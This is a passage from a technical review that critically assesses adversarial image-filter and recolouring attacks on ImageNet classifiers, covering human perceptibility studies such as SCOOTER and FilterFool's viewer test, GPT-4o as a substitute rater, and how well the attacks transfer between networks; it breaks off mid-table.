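Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had seen the same concentration on a few labels with their fixed patterns. They suggested that these dominant labels take up large regions of the space of possible images, so a single change pushes many different photographs into them. A high success rate can therefore come largely from one repeated mistake, which a service could notice if it suddenly tagged many photos as window screens.

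### Transfer between the three classifiers

Each figure in the transfer table is a kernel's success rate on a classifier divided by the success rate of the kernel trained for that classifier. All the kernels are 3×3.

| PSNR | Kernel trained on | VGG-13 | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | VGG-13 | 100% | 102% | 96% |
| 20 | ResNet-50 | 93% | 100% | 82% |
| 20 | Inception-V3 | 86% | 69% | 100% |
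| 30 | VGG-13 | 100% | 98% | 102% |
| 30 | ResNet-50 | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| 30 | Inception-V3 | 91% | 75% | 100% |

If the kernels at PSNR 20 are those trained on 3,000 photographs, the VGG kernel's 96% on Inception means 96% of 31%, or about 30% of photographs rather than nearly all of them. The same conversion gives about 52% for the VGG kernel on ResNet and 74% for the ResNet kernel on VGG. These estimates include any errors that an ordinary filter of the same strength would cause.

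The 102% on ResNet is probably because the VGG kernel's typical change is about 5% larger than the ResNet kernel's. The VGG kernel had a PSNR of 19.9, and the ResNet kernel had 20.3.

The same conversion casts doubt on the earlier claim that the Inception kernel fooled ResNet almost three times as often as it fooled Inception. At a PSNR of 20, the table implies fooling rates of about 35% on ResNet and 31% on Inception.

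Warnecke and Rieck suggest that the kernels transfer well because so few weights can encode little that is specific to one classifier. However, the drop to about 50% for the ResNet kernel at a PSNR of 30 shows that even a kernel with 27 weights can work better against one classifier than another. The larger distortion at a PSNR of 20 may explain some of the better transfer there, since a large enough distortion confuses most classifiers.

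### How visible the changes are

The introduction describes the changes as "hardly noticeable" at a PSNR above 20. Later, Warnecke and Rieck describe the images at 20 as more visibly altered, with blurred spots, and use the word "imperceptible" only for those at 30. They chose 20 by looking at the results themselves and did not test either setting with other viewers.

The preprint reports success rates for trained kernels only at a PSNR of about 20. At 30, it gives only the relative transfer figures and the shares of wrong labels, neither of which shows how many photographs fooled the classifier. For example, a kernel would have a relative transfer figure of 102% if it fooled 5.1% of the photographs and the classifier's own kernel fooled 5%.

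## How people judge whether the edited image looks natural

Warnecke and Rieck judged the visibility of their kernels by eye, and the EdgeFool paper offers example pictures in place of ratings from viewers. Other researchers asked outside viewers or used automatic scores, but they did not all measure the same thing. Claims that an edited picture looks natural can refer to any of four questions:

- Can a viewer see a difference from the original?
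- Does the picture look modified when the viewer sees it alone?
- Does it match what an ordinary filter would produce?
- Do people like it?

In the earlier sharpening example, α = 5 turned a grey wall's pixel values of 100 and 104 into 90 and 114. If an adversarial sharpener produces 91 and 113 instead, the change is obvious next to the original, because the wall's texture has 5.5 times its old contrast. The picture probably looks edited even on its own, since few painted walls are that grainy. But it imitates the plain filter almost perfectly, because each value is within one level of that filter's result.

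Now suppose another adversarial sharpener works at α = 0.5 and leaves a faint blotch on the wall. Seen alone, this picture may pass for an unedited photograph, and some people may prefer it to a slightly soft original. But it fails as an imitation of the plain filter's output, which has no blotch.

| Question | Accurate copy of strong sharpening | Mild sharpening with a faint blotch |
|---|---|---|
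| Visible difference from the original? | yes | yes, side by side |
| Looks modified when seen alone? | probably | probably not |
| Matches the plain filter? | yes | no |
| Do people like it? | some may not | many may |

### FilterFool's pictures beside the plain filter's

For FilterFool, Shamsabadi and colleagues tested how well the adversarial images match the plain filter's output. For each of the four target filters, they ranked the 3,000 adversarial images by their SSIM with the plain-filtered versions and split the ranking into low, middle and high groups. They drew five images at random from each group, for a total of 15 per filter and 60 in all.

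The researchers showed 33 people each adversarial image for seven seconds, together with its plain-filtered version and the original. They then asked, "Are there any differences between these two filtered images?" On average, 83.41% of the answers were "no", with a spread of ±9.83 points. If everyone judged all 60 pairs, viewers reported a difference in about 330 of 1,980 answers.

People sometimes report differences that do not exist, and the paper gives no answer rate for pairs of identical pictures, so it is hard to tell how many of those 330 reports the attack caused. If viewers had answered "no" for 90% of identical pairs, the attack would account for about 7 percentage points of the reported differences, compared with about 16 if they had answered "no" for 99%.

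Inattention would have the opposite effect, because a viewer who noticed nothing in seven seconds would answer "no" every time and make the imitation look perfect. Including some pairs with a known, visible difference would have shown how much the viewers were missing. The average also combines four filters that may have performed differently. For example, three at 90% and one at 64% would give almost the same average.

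The SSIM scores agree with the viewers' answers. SSIM between the adversarial and plain-filtered images averaged 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the filter and the classifier. Non-linear detail enhancement had the lowest scores, and images made for AlexNet scored slightly lower than those made for the two ResNets. The scores are high partly because FilterFool's loss rewards similarity to the plain-filtered image.

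SSIM can also compare an edited image with the original. The adversarial log filter and the plain log filter both scored 0.97, although the adversarial one changed far more labels. This is good evidence that the attack didn't need a larger edit than the plain filter, but weaker evidence about what people see. BIM's faint noise scored 0.95, so by SSIM it is a bigger change than the log filter's adjustment of the tones.

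### A stricter definition

Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER (published in 2025, revised in 2026), a procedure for human studies, to test whether altered pictures look modified when shown by themselves. They first defined "unrestricted adversarial example", a term that earlier papers had used loosely.

The definition starts with an original image x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. A transformation without a norm limit on the pixel changes turns x into x′. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

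1. The label that people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
2. The classifier gives x′ a different label from the one people most often give it.
3. The average human rating of how real the altered images look is within a tolerance Δ of the average for originals.

The starting assumption excludes some easy successes. ImageNet has separate labels for "cradle" and "teddy bear", so switching between them is not a mistake when a photograph shows a teddy bear in a cradle. The definition also excludes photographs that the classifier already mislabelled, which would remove more than a quarter of FilterFool's test set for ResNet50.

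Fazlija and colleagues' third condition, Δ-imperceptibility, compares altered pictures with unaltered photographs from the same collection. A viewer need not see any picture next to its original, and the edit doesn't have to be invisible. A red barn that an attack has turned grey can pass because grey barns exist. ImageNet photographs are often old, badly lit and low in resolution, so an altered picture with the same flaws can pass too.

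The condition uses averages, so it describes an attack as a whole better than it describes any single image. A few garish images among many convincing ones might not change the average by more than Δ.

### How SCOOTER collects ratings

Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online service for paid studies. They accepted only people who described themselves as fluent in English and not colour-blind, then screened them in three stages:

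- **Colour vision.** Participants had to read five dotted test images correctly, including one with no digit in it.
- **Comprehension.** They read an explanation of what counts as a modified picture, then had to find the modified picture in at least five of six pairs.
- **Attention.** The main task included three badly corrupted photographs and three pictures with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more of these six checks was out.

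For the first experiment, the researchers invited 128 people and kept 74. Seventeen failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test, 5 failed the attention checks, and the other 16 dropped out or had technical problems. Many who failed the colour test never chose the option "I don't see a digit", which suggests that some were careless rather than colour-blind.

Across six experiments, 346 people completed the task, and each person rated the images from one attack. They saw 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, in random order and without a time limit. They typically spent about six seconds on each. The scale has five points:

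| −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| definitely modified | probably modified | unsure | probably real | definitely real |

The photographs came from a set of 2,966 ImageNet images. The researchers had checked them by hand and removed or cropped those with watermarks, coloured borders or other visible edits. The source classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to 4 levels out of 255 in each pixel value.

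The study's setup favoured detection because its public title was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", half of the main images were altered, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Someone scrolling past the same pictures on a phone would probably notice less. The participants were also young, with a median age of 29, and people from South Africa were overrepresented.

### Testing whether two averages are close enough

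Researchers normally use a significance test to show that two averages differ. SCOOTER needs to show that they are nearly the same. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small or noisy study can easily miss one.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the average ratings of altered and unaltered photographs differ by more than a chosen bound. The attack passes only if the data convincingly contradict that assumption. SCOOTER sets the bound at ±0.2 rating points, so if unaltered photographs average 0.92, the altered ones must average between 0.72 and 1.12.

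The procedure consists of two one-sided tests, both of which must succeed. The first is meant to rule out that altered pictures look more real by over 0.2 points, and the second that they look less real by over 0.2 points. Passing both at the usual 5% significance level is equivalent to the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lying between −0.2 and +0.2.

Suppose that unaltered photographs average 0.92 and altered ones average 0.82, a gap of 0.10. The verdict then depends on the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the gap:

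| Standard error | Ordinary test | 90% interval for the gap | Equivalence within ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | no significant difference | −0.06 to 0.26 | not shown |
| 0.03 | significant difference | 0.05 to 0.15 | shown |

An ordinary test detects no difference in the noisy data, although the gap might be as large as 0.26. The precise data show a real difference, but it is too small to matter under the chosen bound. SCOOTER also uses a statistical model that accounts for each participant seeing a different random selection of images.

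Fazlija and colleagues based the bound on their first three experiments. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each experiment and recorded how the average rating of unaltered photographs varied from group to group. The range was widest in the SemanticAdv experiment, from 0.748 to 1.114. The average for all participants in that experiment was 0.921, so the largest deviation was about 0.19.

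This shows how much an average can vary with the choice of participants, but not how large a gap would matter in practice. A different argument could justify a bound of 0.1 or 0.4. The published verdicts would be the same with either bound, because every attack missed by far more.

### Six attacks that people noticed

Fazlija and colleagues tested three attacks that change colours (SemanticAdv, cAdv and Natural Color Fool) and three that use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Among the diffusion attacks, DiffAttack and ACA alter the model's compressed representation of the photograph, while AdvPP generates new versions that should resemble the original but still get the wrong label.

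| Attack | Success rate | Unaltered photographs | Altered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the bound. Failing the test does not by itself prove that two sets of images look different, but these gaps are large enough to make that conclusion safe. A seventh attack, built to fool classifiers it had no access to, also failed. Its images averaged −0.52, compared with 0.49 for the unaltered photographs.

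People were also cautious about real photographs, rating them about 0.9 on average in most experiments, slightly below "probably real". In the AdvPP and ACA experiments, the average was lower and participants spent over eight seconds on each image. The altered images were apparently convincing enough to make people doubt the real ones. The gap between the average ratings of real and altered images is therefore a better basis for comparing attacks than the altered images' average alone.

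People rated images from SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six attacks, as more natural than those from three more elaborate ones. This may be partly because they rated only images that fooled the classifier. SemanticAdv fooled it on 14.2% of the photographs, and these may have been the ones that needed the smallest colour shifts.

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate doesn't correlate with how hard it is to notice. But across the six attacks in their figures, the rank correlation between success rate and how unnatural the images looked is about 0.7, where 1 would mean that more successful attacks always looked worse. Six attacks are too few to establish a trend or to rule one out.

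The choice of classifier probably made the pictures look worse. Fazlija and colleagues note that a classifier trained to resist attacks may require more obtrusive changes, and that their own pictures look more extreme than the published examples for cAdv and Natural Color Fool. SemanticAdv fooled an ordinary ResNet50 about 89% of the time, which means that many photographs needed only shifts that the defended classifier withstood. The ratings are therefore strong evidence about attacks on a defended classifier, but weaker evidence about attacks on an ordinary one.

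### Why cAdv looked better in an earlier study

The paper that introduced cAdv, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, reports a much better result for its pictures. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw an adversarial image and an unaltered one together for three seconds and then picked the more realistic one. The score is the fraction of times they picked the adversarial image, which would be 0.5 if they could not tell the two apart. The main versions of cAdv scored between 0.427 and 0.476, and the version closest to the one in SCOOTER scored 0.473.

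The paper treats such scores as a sign that workers had trouble telling the images apart. They did have trouble, but they seem to have done slightly better than chance. Each attack had 600 pairs, with at least ten judgements per pair. With 6,000 independent judgements, the standard error would be about 0.006, and 0.473 would be roughly four standard errors below 0.5. The true uncertainty is larger because the same workers and pictures appear repeatedly.

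Most of the pairs must also have combined two different photographs, rather than showing one photograph before and after editing, because each attack had 600 different pairs but only 200 adversarial images. The subject of the photograph therefore affects the choice. For BIM, the scores ranged from 0.27 for photocopiers to 0.75 for mergansers, a kind of duck, and for cAdv from 0.30 to 0.65 for the same two subjects. These differences are far larger than those between most of the attacks.

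The study still offers one useful comparison, between cAdv and a stronger version of BIM that the researchers made. The stronger BIM's largest pixel changes averaged 0.347 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score fell to 0.332. cAdv's changes were larger, at 0.448, but it scored higher, at 0.473. Viewers evidently tolerated large, smooth colour changes better than large amounts of noise.

SCOOTER's participants had more time, had practised finding unusual colours and saw pictures made to fool a more resistant classifier. Any of these differences could help explain why they rated cAdv's pictures close to "definitely modified". Only an experiment that changes one condition at a time could show which mattered most.

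### Substitutes for human viewers

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so a cheaper method would be useful. Fazlija and colleagues gave the same rating task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024 that accepts both images and text. It rated pictures one at a time, for less than a fifth of a US cent each.

| Images | Average human rating | Average GPT-4o rating | Correct GPT-4o ratings |
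|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |

A rating counts as correct if it is positive for an unaltered photograph or negative for an altered one. GPT-4o recognised most of the images from four attacks as altered but accepted most of AdvPP's as real, although people on average did not. It could serve as a first check to reject obvious failures, but a pass would be weak evidence that an image would fool people. GPT-4o is also an old model by late 2026, and newer models may perform differently.

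Automatic quality scores were less reliable. Several compare the whole set of altered images with the originals. The Fréchet distance, for instance, uses a neural network to turn each picture into a list of features, then compares the averages and spreads of those features across the two sets. Natural Color Fool had the best distance, at 147, and AdvPP had the worst, at 1,865. In a combined ranking of eight scores, Natural Color Fool again came first and ACA and AdvPP came last, almost the reverse of the human ranking.

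Differences in set size may explain part of this reversal. The Fréchet distance tends to be larger for small samples, and AdvPP produced 241 successful images, while Natural Color Fool produced about 2,700. A fair comparison would use sets of equal size made from the same photographs.

Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 scores that compare each altered image with its original, including SSIM and PSNR. Warnecke and Rieck used PSNR to set the strength of their kernels. Fazlija and colleagues measured the correlation between each score's ranking of the images and the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The best result was 0.459, for TOPIQ on SemanticAdv's images. SSIM did worst on those images, at 0.071. PSNR did best on Natural Color Fool's images, but its correlation was only 0.149.

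These scores should not be dismissed entirely, for two reasons. First, they measure distance from the original, while the participants judged each picture without seeing the original. A red barn recolored grey is very different from the original but can still look real. Second, the human ratings of individual pictures were noisy. Natural Color Fool's images received fewer than two ratings each on average, so even a perfect metric could not have matched them closely. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, and TOPIQ's correlation there was still only 0.097.

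Shamsabadi and colleagues based ColorFool's natural colour ranges on colours that people had suggested for objects in greyscale pictures. They then assessed the finished images with an automatic quality measure rather than a panel of viewers, which leaves open whether the ranges made the images look natural to people.

### An honest retouch could fail too

SCOOTER's instructions tell participants that a picture is modified if someone has edited it in any form, with examples including Instagram filters, greyscale conversion and unusually sharp edges. Participants then practised on pictures the researchers had edited with an online photo-filter tool. Someone who follows these instructions should give a visibly sharpened holiday photograph a low rating, even if nobody sharpened it to fool a classifier.

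An enhancement filter can therefore fail SCOOTER's test and still do what its designers claim. In an invented example, unaltered photographs have an average rating of 0.92, plain-sharpened ones −0.60 and adversarially sharpened ones −0.65. The adversarial images miss SCOOTER's bound by a wide margin because they average 1.57 below the unaltered photographs. But they average only 0.05 below the plain-sharpened images, so the attack has added almost nothing that people notice.

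Fazlija and colleagues did not test EdgeFool, FilterFool, ColorFool or ACE, or include a plain filter for comparison. Their colour results are a reason for caution about attacks that recolour whole scenes, but they provide little evidence about sharpening or gamma correction. AdvPP is the closest to a sharpening filter because it tends to sharpen edges slightly, but it also deforms background objects, so its rating can't stand in for a sharpening filter's.

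The most direct test of the filters' central claim would be an equivalence test between adversarial and plain-filtered images. FilterFool's study compared the right pictures but had no equivalence bound and reported no control pairs. SCOOTER has the bound and the screening but compares altered images with unedited photographs. A study that combined the two could work as follows:

1. Researchers choose photographs that the classifier labels correctly and make a plain-filtered and an adversarial version of each at the same setting.
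2. Participants rate pictures one at a time on SCOOTER's scale. Each person sees only one version of any photograph, so nobody can compare versions from memory.
3. The main analysis tests whether the average ratings of the adversarial and plain-filtered images differ by less than a bound that the researchers have fixed in advance.
4. Unedited photographs in the same study show how much the plain filter itself lowers the ratings.

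The researchers would need to report each filter and strength separately. At α = 5, the plain filter may already look so harsh that participants give both versions the lowest rating. The two averages would then match even if the attack had added ugly artefacts. A second task with pairs of pictures would help catch this. It should include identical pairs, to measure false alarms, and pairs with a small known difference, to measure how often people miss it.

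Neither task would show whether people like the result. To test that, participants would have to choose which version of a photograph, including the original, they would keep or post.

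## How well the edits fool classifiers they were not made for

Photo services rarely let outsiders inspect their classifiers, so an adversarial image that fools only the classifier it was made for is of little use, even if it looks natural.

### How researchers count transfer

Papers calculate transfer rates in three ways. Suppose an attack edits 100 photographs. Before the edit, the target classifier labels 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. After the edit, it mislabels 16 of the 80 and gives 8 of the 20 a different wrong label.

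Shamsabadi and colleagues count every changed label, which gives 24%. Yuan and colleagues count every wrong label, including the 20 that were already wrong before the edit, which gives 36%. Zhao and colleagues count only photographs that both classifiers labelled the same way before the edit. If there are 70 of these and the edit changes 9 of their labels, the rate is 13%. Such photographs tend to be easy to classify, so the rates for ACE, Zhao and colleagues' colour curve, look low compared with the others.

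The transfer rates in the FilterFool paper's table must count changed labels, although the paper at one point describes transfer as a difference in accuracy. AlexNet misclassified 48.3% of the unedited photographs, so DeepFool's transfer rate of 1.8% would be impossible if those mistakes counted as successful transfers.

### Why an edit might transfer

Classifiers trained on the same photographs may rely on the same cues. The cAdv attack recolours photographs with a colouring network. With no limits on its colours, it turned a grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the picture "tench", a fish, although the car on the road was still clearly visible. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* suggests that the blue made the scene look like a fish in the sea. Other classifiers that associate blue with tench might make the same mistake. The paper also reports patches in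 cAdv's pictures where the colour changes but the brightness does not. Natural photographs seldom contain such patches, so classifiers trained on ImageNet may all handle them badly.

A large edit can also transfer without any shared cue, because it damages the picture enough that most classifiers mislabel it. Some classifiers are easy to fool with even a small edit, since a slight change in brightness may swap their two highest logits if these are nearly equal.

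These causes produce different patterns of results. If attacks transfer because classifiers rely on the same cues, they should transfer best between similar networks. If the size of the edit is responsible, the plain filter should do almost as well as the adversarial one. If the target classifier is weak, many kinds of edit should fool it at high rates, whichever classifier the attacker used to make them.

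### The FilterFool comparison

Shamsabadi and colleagues made adversarial versions of 3,000 ImageNet photographs on each of three classifiers and tested them on the other two. These are the results for images made on ResNet50:

| Attack | ResNet50 (source) | ResNet18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| BIM | 100% | 12.7% | 3.7% |
| FilterFool, log transformation | 100% | 16.8% | 17.5% |
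| BIM, aimed at the least likely label | 100% | 17.3% | 9.7% |
| FilterFool, gamma correction (γ = 0.5) | 99.9% | 29.2% | 40.2% |
| FilterFool, linear detail enhancement (α = 1) | 100% | 30.3% | 40.2% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 34.6% | 59.2% |
| EdgeFool | 98.1% | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| FilterFool, non-linear detail enhancement | 100% | 40.7% | 52.3% |
| FGSM, aimed at the least likely label | 85.0% | 48.3% | 41.4% |
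| SemanticAdv | 89.0% | 54.0% | 77.0% |

All the noise attacks in the table transfer better to ResNet18, which has the same basic design as ResNet50, than to AlexNet. The enhancement filters and colour attacks transfer better to AlexNet. For visible edits, the target's weakness seems to matter more than its resemblance to the source classifier.

SemanticAdv transfers best. Shamsabadi and colleagues had already attributed its lead over EdgeFool to its large colour distortions.

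### Subtracting the plain filter

The FilterFool paper reports transfer rates without subtracting the plain filter's errors, but its figures allow the subtraction in some cases. Plain non-linear detail enhancement changes 29% of ResNet50's labels, and a plain log transformation changes 6%. These rates are baselines for adversarial images made on ResNet18 or AlexNet and tested on ResNet50. EdgeFool uses the same sharpening curves and settings as plain non-linear detail enhancement, so 29% is a reasonable baseline for it too.

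| Attack, tested on ResNet50 | Plain filter | Made on ResNet18 | Made on AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeFool | 29% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| FilterFool, non-linear detail enhancement | 29% | 33.1% | 32.4% |
| FilterFool, log transformation | 6% | 14.6% | 15.4% |

EdgeFool fools unseen classifiers no more often than the plain filter does. FilterFool fools them 3 to 4 percentage points more often than non-linear sharpening does, so the sharpening alone could account for nearly nine tenths of its transfer. With 3,000 photographs, chance produces differences of about one point, so FilterFool's gain is probably real, but EdgeFool's small deficit is probably due to chance.

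The attack accounts for more of the transfer with the log filter, about 60%, because it adds about 9 points to the plain filter's 6%. But those 9 points are close to what BIM achieves with faint noise, which fooled ResNet50 10.9% of the time when made on ResNet18.

Subtracting the number of labels changed by the plain filter from the number changed by the adversarial filter gives only the attack's net effect. If the plain filter changes 29 labels in 100 and the adversarial filter changes 33, the 33 may include all 29 plus 4 more, or only 20 of them plus 13 others. In the second case, the attack had a larger effect than the difference of 4. Comparing the two versions of each photograph would show which case is true.

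The same calculation would be misleading for gamma correction and linear sharpening, because the paper's text gives their plain-filter rates only at a strength of 5, while the transfer rates are for γ = 0.5 and α = 1. The text also gives plain-filter rates only for ResNet50, so the high rates on AlexNet, such as 52.3% for non-linear sharpening, have no baseline. AlexNet is less accurate than ResNet50, so the plain filter probably changes more than 29% of its labels.

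A second pattern in the results is consistent with the filter itself causing most of the misclassifications. If an attack exploits cues that similar networks share, images made to fool ResNet18 should fool ResNet50 more often than images made to fool AlexNet do.

| Attack, tested on ResNet50 | Made on ResNet18 | Made on AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, aimed at the least likely label | 41.8% | 26.6% |
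| BIM | 10.9% | 3.8% |
| DeepFool | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| ColorFool | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| FilterFool, gamma correction | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| FilterFool, linear detail enhancement | 24.5% | 23.7% |

The source classifier matters a great deal for the noise attacks but hardly at all for EdgeFool or any of FilterFool's four filters, where the two rates are always within a point of each other. FGSM's step has the same size whichever classifier supplies the gradient, so its advantage on the related network must come from the direction of the change.

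ColorFool's rate also falls by half, but for a different reason. It makes larger colour shifts with each try and stops at the first success. AlexNet is fooled after few tries, so the images made to fool it have smaller changes. FilterFool aims for a fixed filter strength and makes a similar edit for every source classifier.

Even the 9 points that the attack adds to the log filter do not depend on the source. They may come from weaknesses that all three networks share, or from the extra disturbance in the picture. Researchers could tell which by adding random error of the same size as the attack's to the plain-filtered image. If the random error changed as many labels as the attack did, the attack would have transferred nothing beyond the effect of random error.

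### Noise that transfers better

Papers on enhancement filters often present better transfer as an advantage over norm-bounded attacks. In the ColorFool paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues reported that restricted attacks had success rates of at most 41% on another classifier, while unrestricted ones reached 77%. FGSM aimed at the least likely label is a counterexample in their later FilterFool results, where it transferred better from ResNet50 to ResNet18 than EdgeFool and every version of FilterFool. On AlexNet, its success rate was lower than those of EdgeFool and non-linear sharpening, slightly higher than those of gamma correction and linear sharpening, and more than twice the log filter's.

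DeepFool looks for the smallest change that works, so it is a poor representative of norm-bounded attacks. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that BIM's repeated steps overfit to the parameters of the source classifier. FGSM takes only one step and fools its source classifier less often (85.0%, compared with 100% for BIM), but its change depends less on the exact shape of one classifier's boundary. FGSM's transfer rate also lacks a baseline, which would be the rate for random noise of the same strength.

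Other norm-bounded attacks aim for transfer from the start. Translation-invariant BIM (TI-BIM) looks for a change that would still work if the photograph moved by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, so the program blurs the gradient of the original instead, which has nearly the same effect. On ImageNet photographs, this raised BIM's transfer from ResNet50 to ResNet18 from 12.3% to 23.5%, and to AlexNet from 8.7% to 17.6%. ColorFool did much better, with 34.8% and 59.2% in the same experiments. Starting from AlexNet changes the picture:

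| Photographs | TI-BIM, ResNet50 to AlexNet | ColorFool, ResNet50 to AlexNet | TI-BIM, AlexNet to ResNet50 | ColorFool, AlexNet to ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 17.6% | 59.2% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Private scenes | 18.6% | 49.1% | 15.7% | 17.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.3% | 64.1% | 31.5% | 5.9% |

ColorFool succeeds far more often than TI-BIM when the edits are made using the stronger classifier and tested on the weaker one. When the classifiers are swapped, the two attacks do about equally well on ImageNet and the scene images, and TI-BIM succeeds five times as often on CIFAR-10. An attacker who can only experiment on a weak classifier would therefore gain little by using ColorFool instead of TI-BIM against a strong one.

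Ordinary edits can also help noise transfer to other classifiers, without appearing in the finished picture. *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a program that chooses, for each photograph, which of 20 operations to apply while computing the noise. It chose scaling most often. The paper concludes that geometric changes improve transfer more than colour changes, but how often the program picked an operation is only indirect evidence of how much that operation helped.

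### Filter strength and the semantic loss

Shamsabadi and colleagues found that FilterFool fooled its source classifier at every strength of gamma correction and linear sharpening, and that transfer to other classifiers increased as the effect became stronger. The plain filters also caused more errors as they became stronger, so increasing transfer alone is weak evidence of a more effective attack. A better measure is the gap between the error rates of the adversarial and plain filters, and whether it widens as the effect becomes stronger.

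When gamma correction is set to γ = 1, the plain filter does nothing and the network's target is the untouched photograph, so any transfer has to come from the adversarial change. At γ = 0.5 or γ = 5, the darkening or brightening also contributes.

Shamsabadi and colleagues also report that the semantic loss, which pushes the label into a different group, improved transfer by 8% over the margin loss, but they do not say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. The non-linear sharpening images made on ResNet18 changed 33.1% of ResNet50's labels. With the margin loss, the rate would have been 25.1% if the gain was 8 points, below the plain filter's 29%, or 30.6% if the gain was relative, just above the plain filter. Both estimates are uncertain because the 8% may be an average over filters and classifiers.

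They attribute the gain to images that miss the attack's goal on the second classifier but still count. If the attack moves a Shetland sheepdog to "spatula" on the source, the second classifier may respond more weakly and answer "collie", which is still a dog but counts as a changed label.

Few edited images get a label from a different group on a second classifier. ResNet50 gave such a label to 17.3% of the images made to fool ResNet18, 14.8% of those made to fool AlexNet, and about 13% of those given only ordinary sharpening. The attack had 100% semantic success on the classifier it was made for, but its advantage over ordinary sharpening on ResNet50 was only about 2 to 4 points.

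### Colour attacks on more classifiers

Zhao and colleagues tested ACE on five ImageNet classifiers, which gives a better view of how much depends on AlexNet:

| Made on | AlexNet | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | – | 6.3% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| ResNet50 | 48.5% | – | 15.8% | 13.2% | 6.0% |
| VGG19 | 39.5% | 11.3% | – | 10.7% | 10.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 46.5% | 18.5% | 15.2% | – | 5.6% |
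| Inception-v3 | 41.1% | 16.4% | 14.9% | 12.4% | – |

ACE fools AlexNet 40% to 49% of the time, whichever other classifier the edits were made for. On every other target, the rate stays below 19%. Edits made for ResNet50 fool AlexNet 48.5% of the time, while edits made for AlexNet fool ResNet50 6.3% of the time. Reporting only the AlexNet results would therefore make the attack look much more transferable than it is on the other targets.

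ACE's edits transferred better than those of FGSM, BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack in the same paper. For example, FGSM images made on Inception-v3 fooled AlexNet 7.8% of the time and ResNet50 5.4%. But Zhao and colleagues limited FGSM and BIM to changes of 2 levels out of 255 to keep the noise invisible, while ACE's largest change averaged about 46 levels. The comparison therefore shows that a visible recolouring transfers better than nearly invisible noise, but not how ACE would compare with stronger noise.

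In the same experiments, Zhao and colleagues ran ReColorAdv, which replaces one colour with another, once with its usual limit of 16 levels on colour changes and once with a limit of 51 and a faster learning rate. In the second run, its transfer rate from Inception-v3 rose from 9.8% to 31.2% on AlexNet and from 4.5% to 15.6% on ResNet50. The method was otherwise the same, so the larger colour changes probably account for most of the increase.

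Limiting ColorFool to natural colour ranges only slightly reduces how often its images fool other classifiers. Shamsabadi and colleagues found that images made on ResNet50 fooled ResNet18 34.8% of the time with the ranges and 36.2% without them, and AlexNet 59.2% of the time with them and 60.8% without. The trade-off is clearer for cAdv, whose transfer rates dropped as it kept more of the original colours to look realistic, according to *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*. Its images made on ResNet50 had transfer rates of 28.6% to DenseNet121 and 31.0% to VGG19, compared with 17.3% and 13.0% for BIM. These tests used photographs from only ten classes, and the attacks aimed for a chosen wrong label, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for untargeted attacks.

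### Natural Color Fool and its palettes

Yuan and colleagues designed Natural Color Fool for transfer, by letting it recolour the whole picture with typical colours from other photographs. They tested it on convolutional networks and on three vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. The images in this table come from ResNet18:

| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet50 | ViT-S | XCiT-N12 | DeiT-S |
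|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 7.5% | 13.3% | 13.7% | 5.8% |
| ACE | 26.0% | 18.3% | 21.6% | 22.4% | 9.1% |
| ColorFool | 27.8% | 22.9% | 35.5% | 22.3% | 9.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 39.9% | 38.1% | 21.4% | 36.7% | 17.3% |
| cAdv | 40.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 44.9% | 30.4% |
| SemanticAdv | 46.9% | 37.0% | 44.5% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 72.1% | 66.7% | 53.0% | 55.3% | 32.8% |

Natural Color Fool had clearly the highest transfer rate on all five targets. Its average across all the classifiers without added defences was 54.5%, but roughly 12 points of that were mistakes the classifiers already made on the unedited photographs.

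The paper's experiments with parts of the method removed help to separate the recolouring from the adversarial search. The images came from Inception-v3, and the targets were five convolutional networks. With the mistakes on unedited photographs subtracted, the average rates were as follows:

| Version | Average increase in wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Gradient tuning without borrowed colours | about 8 points |
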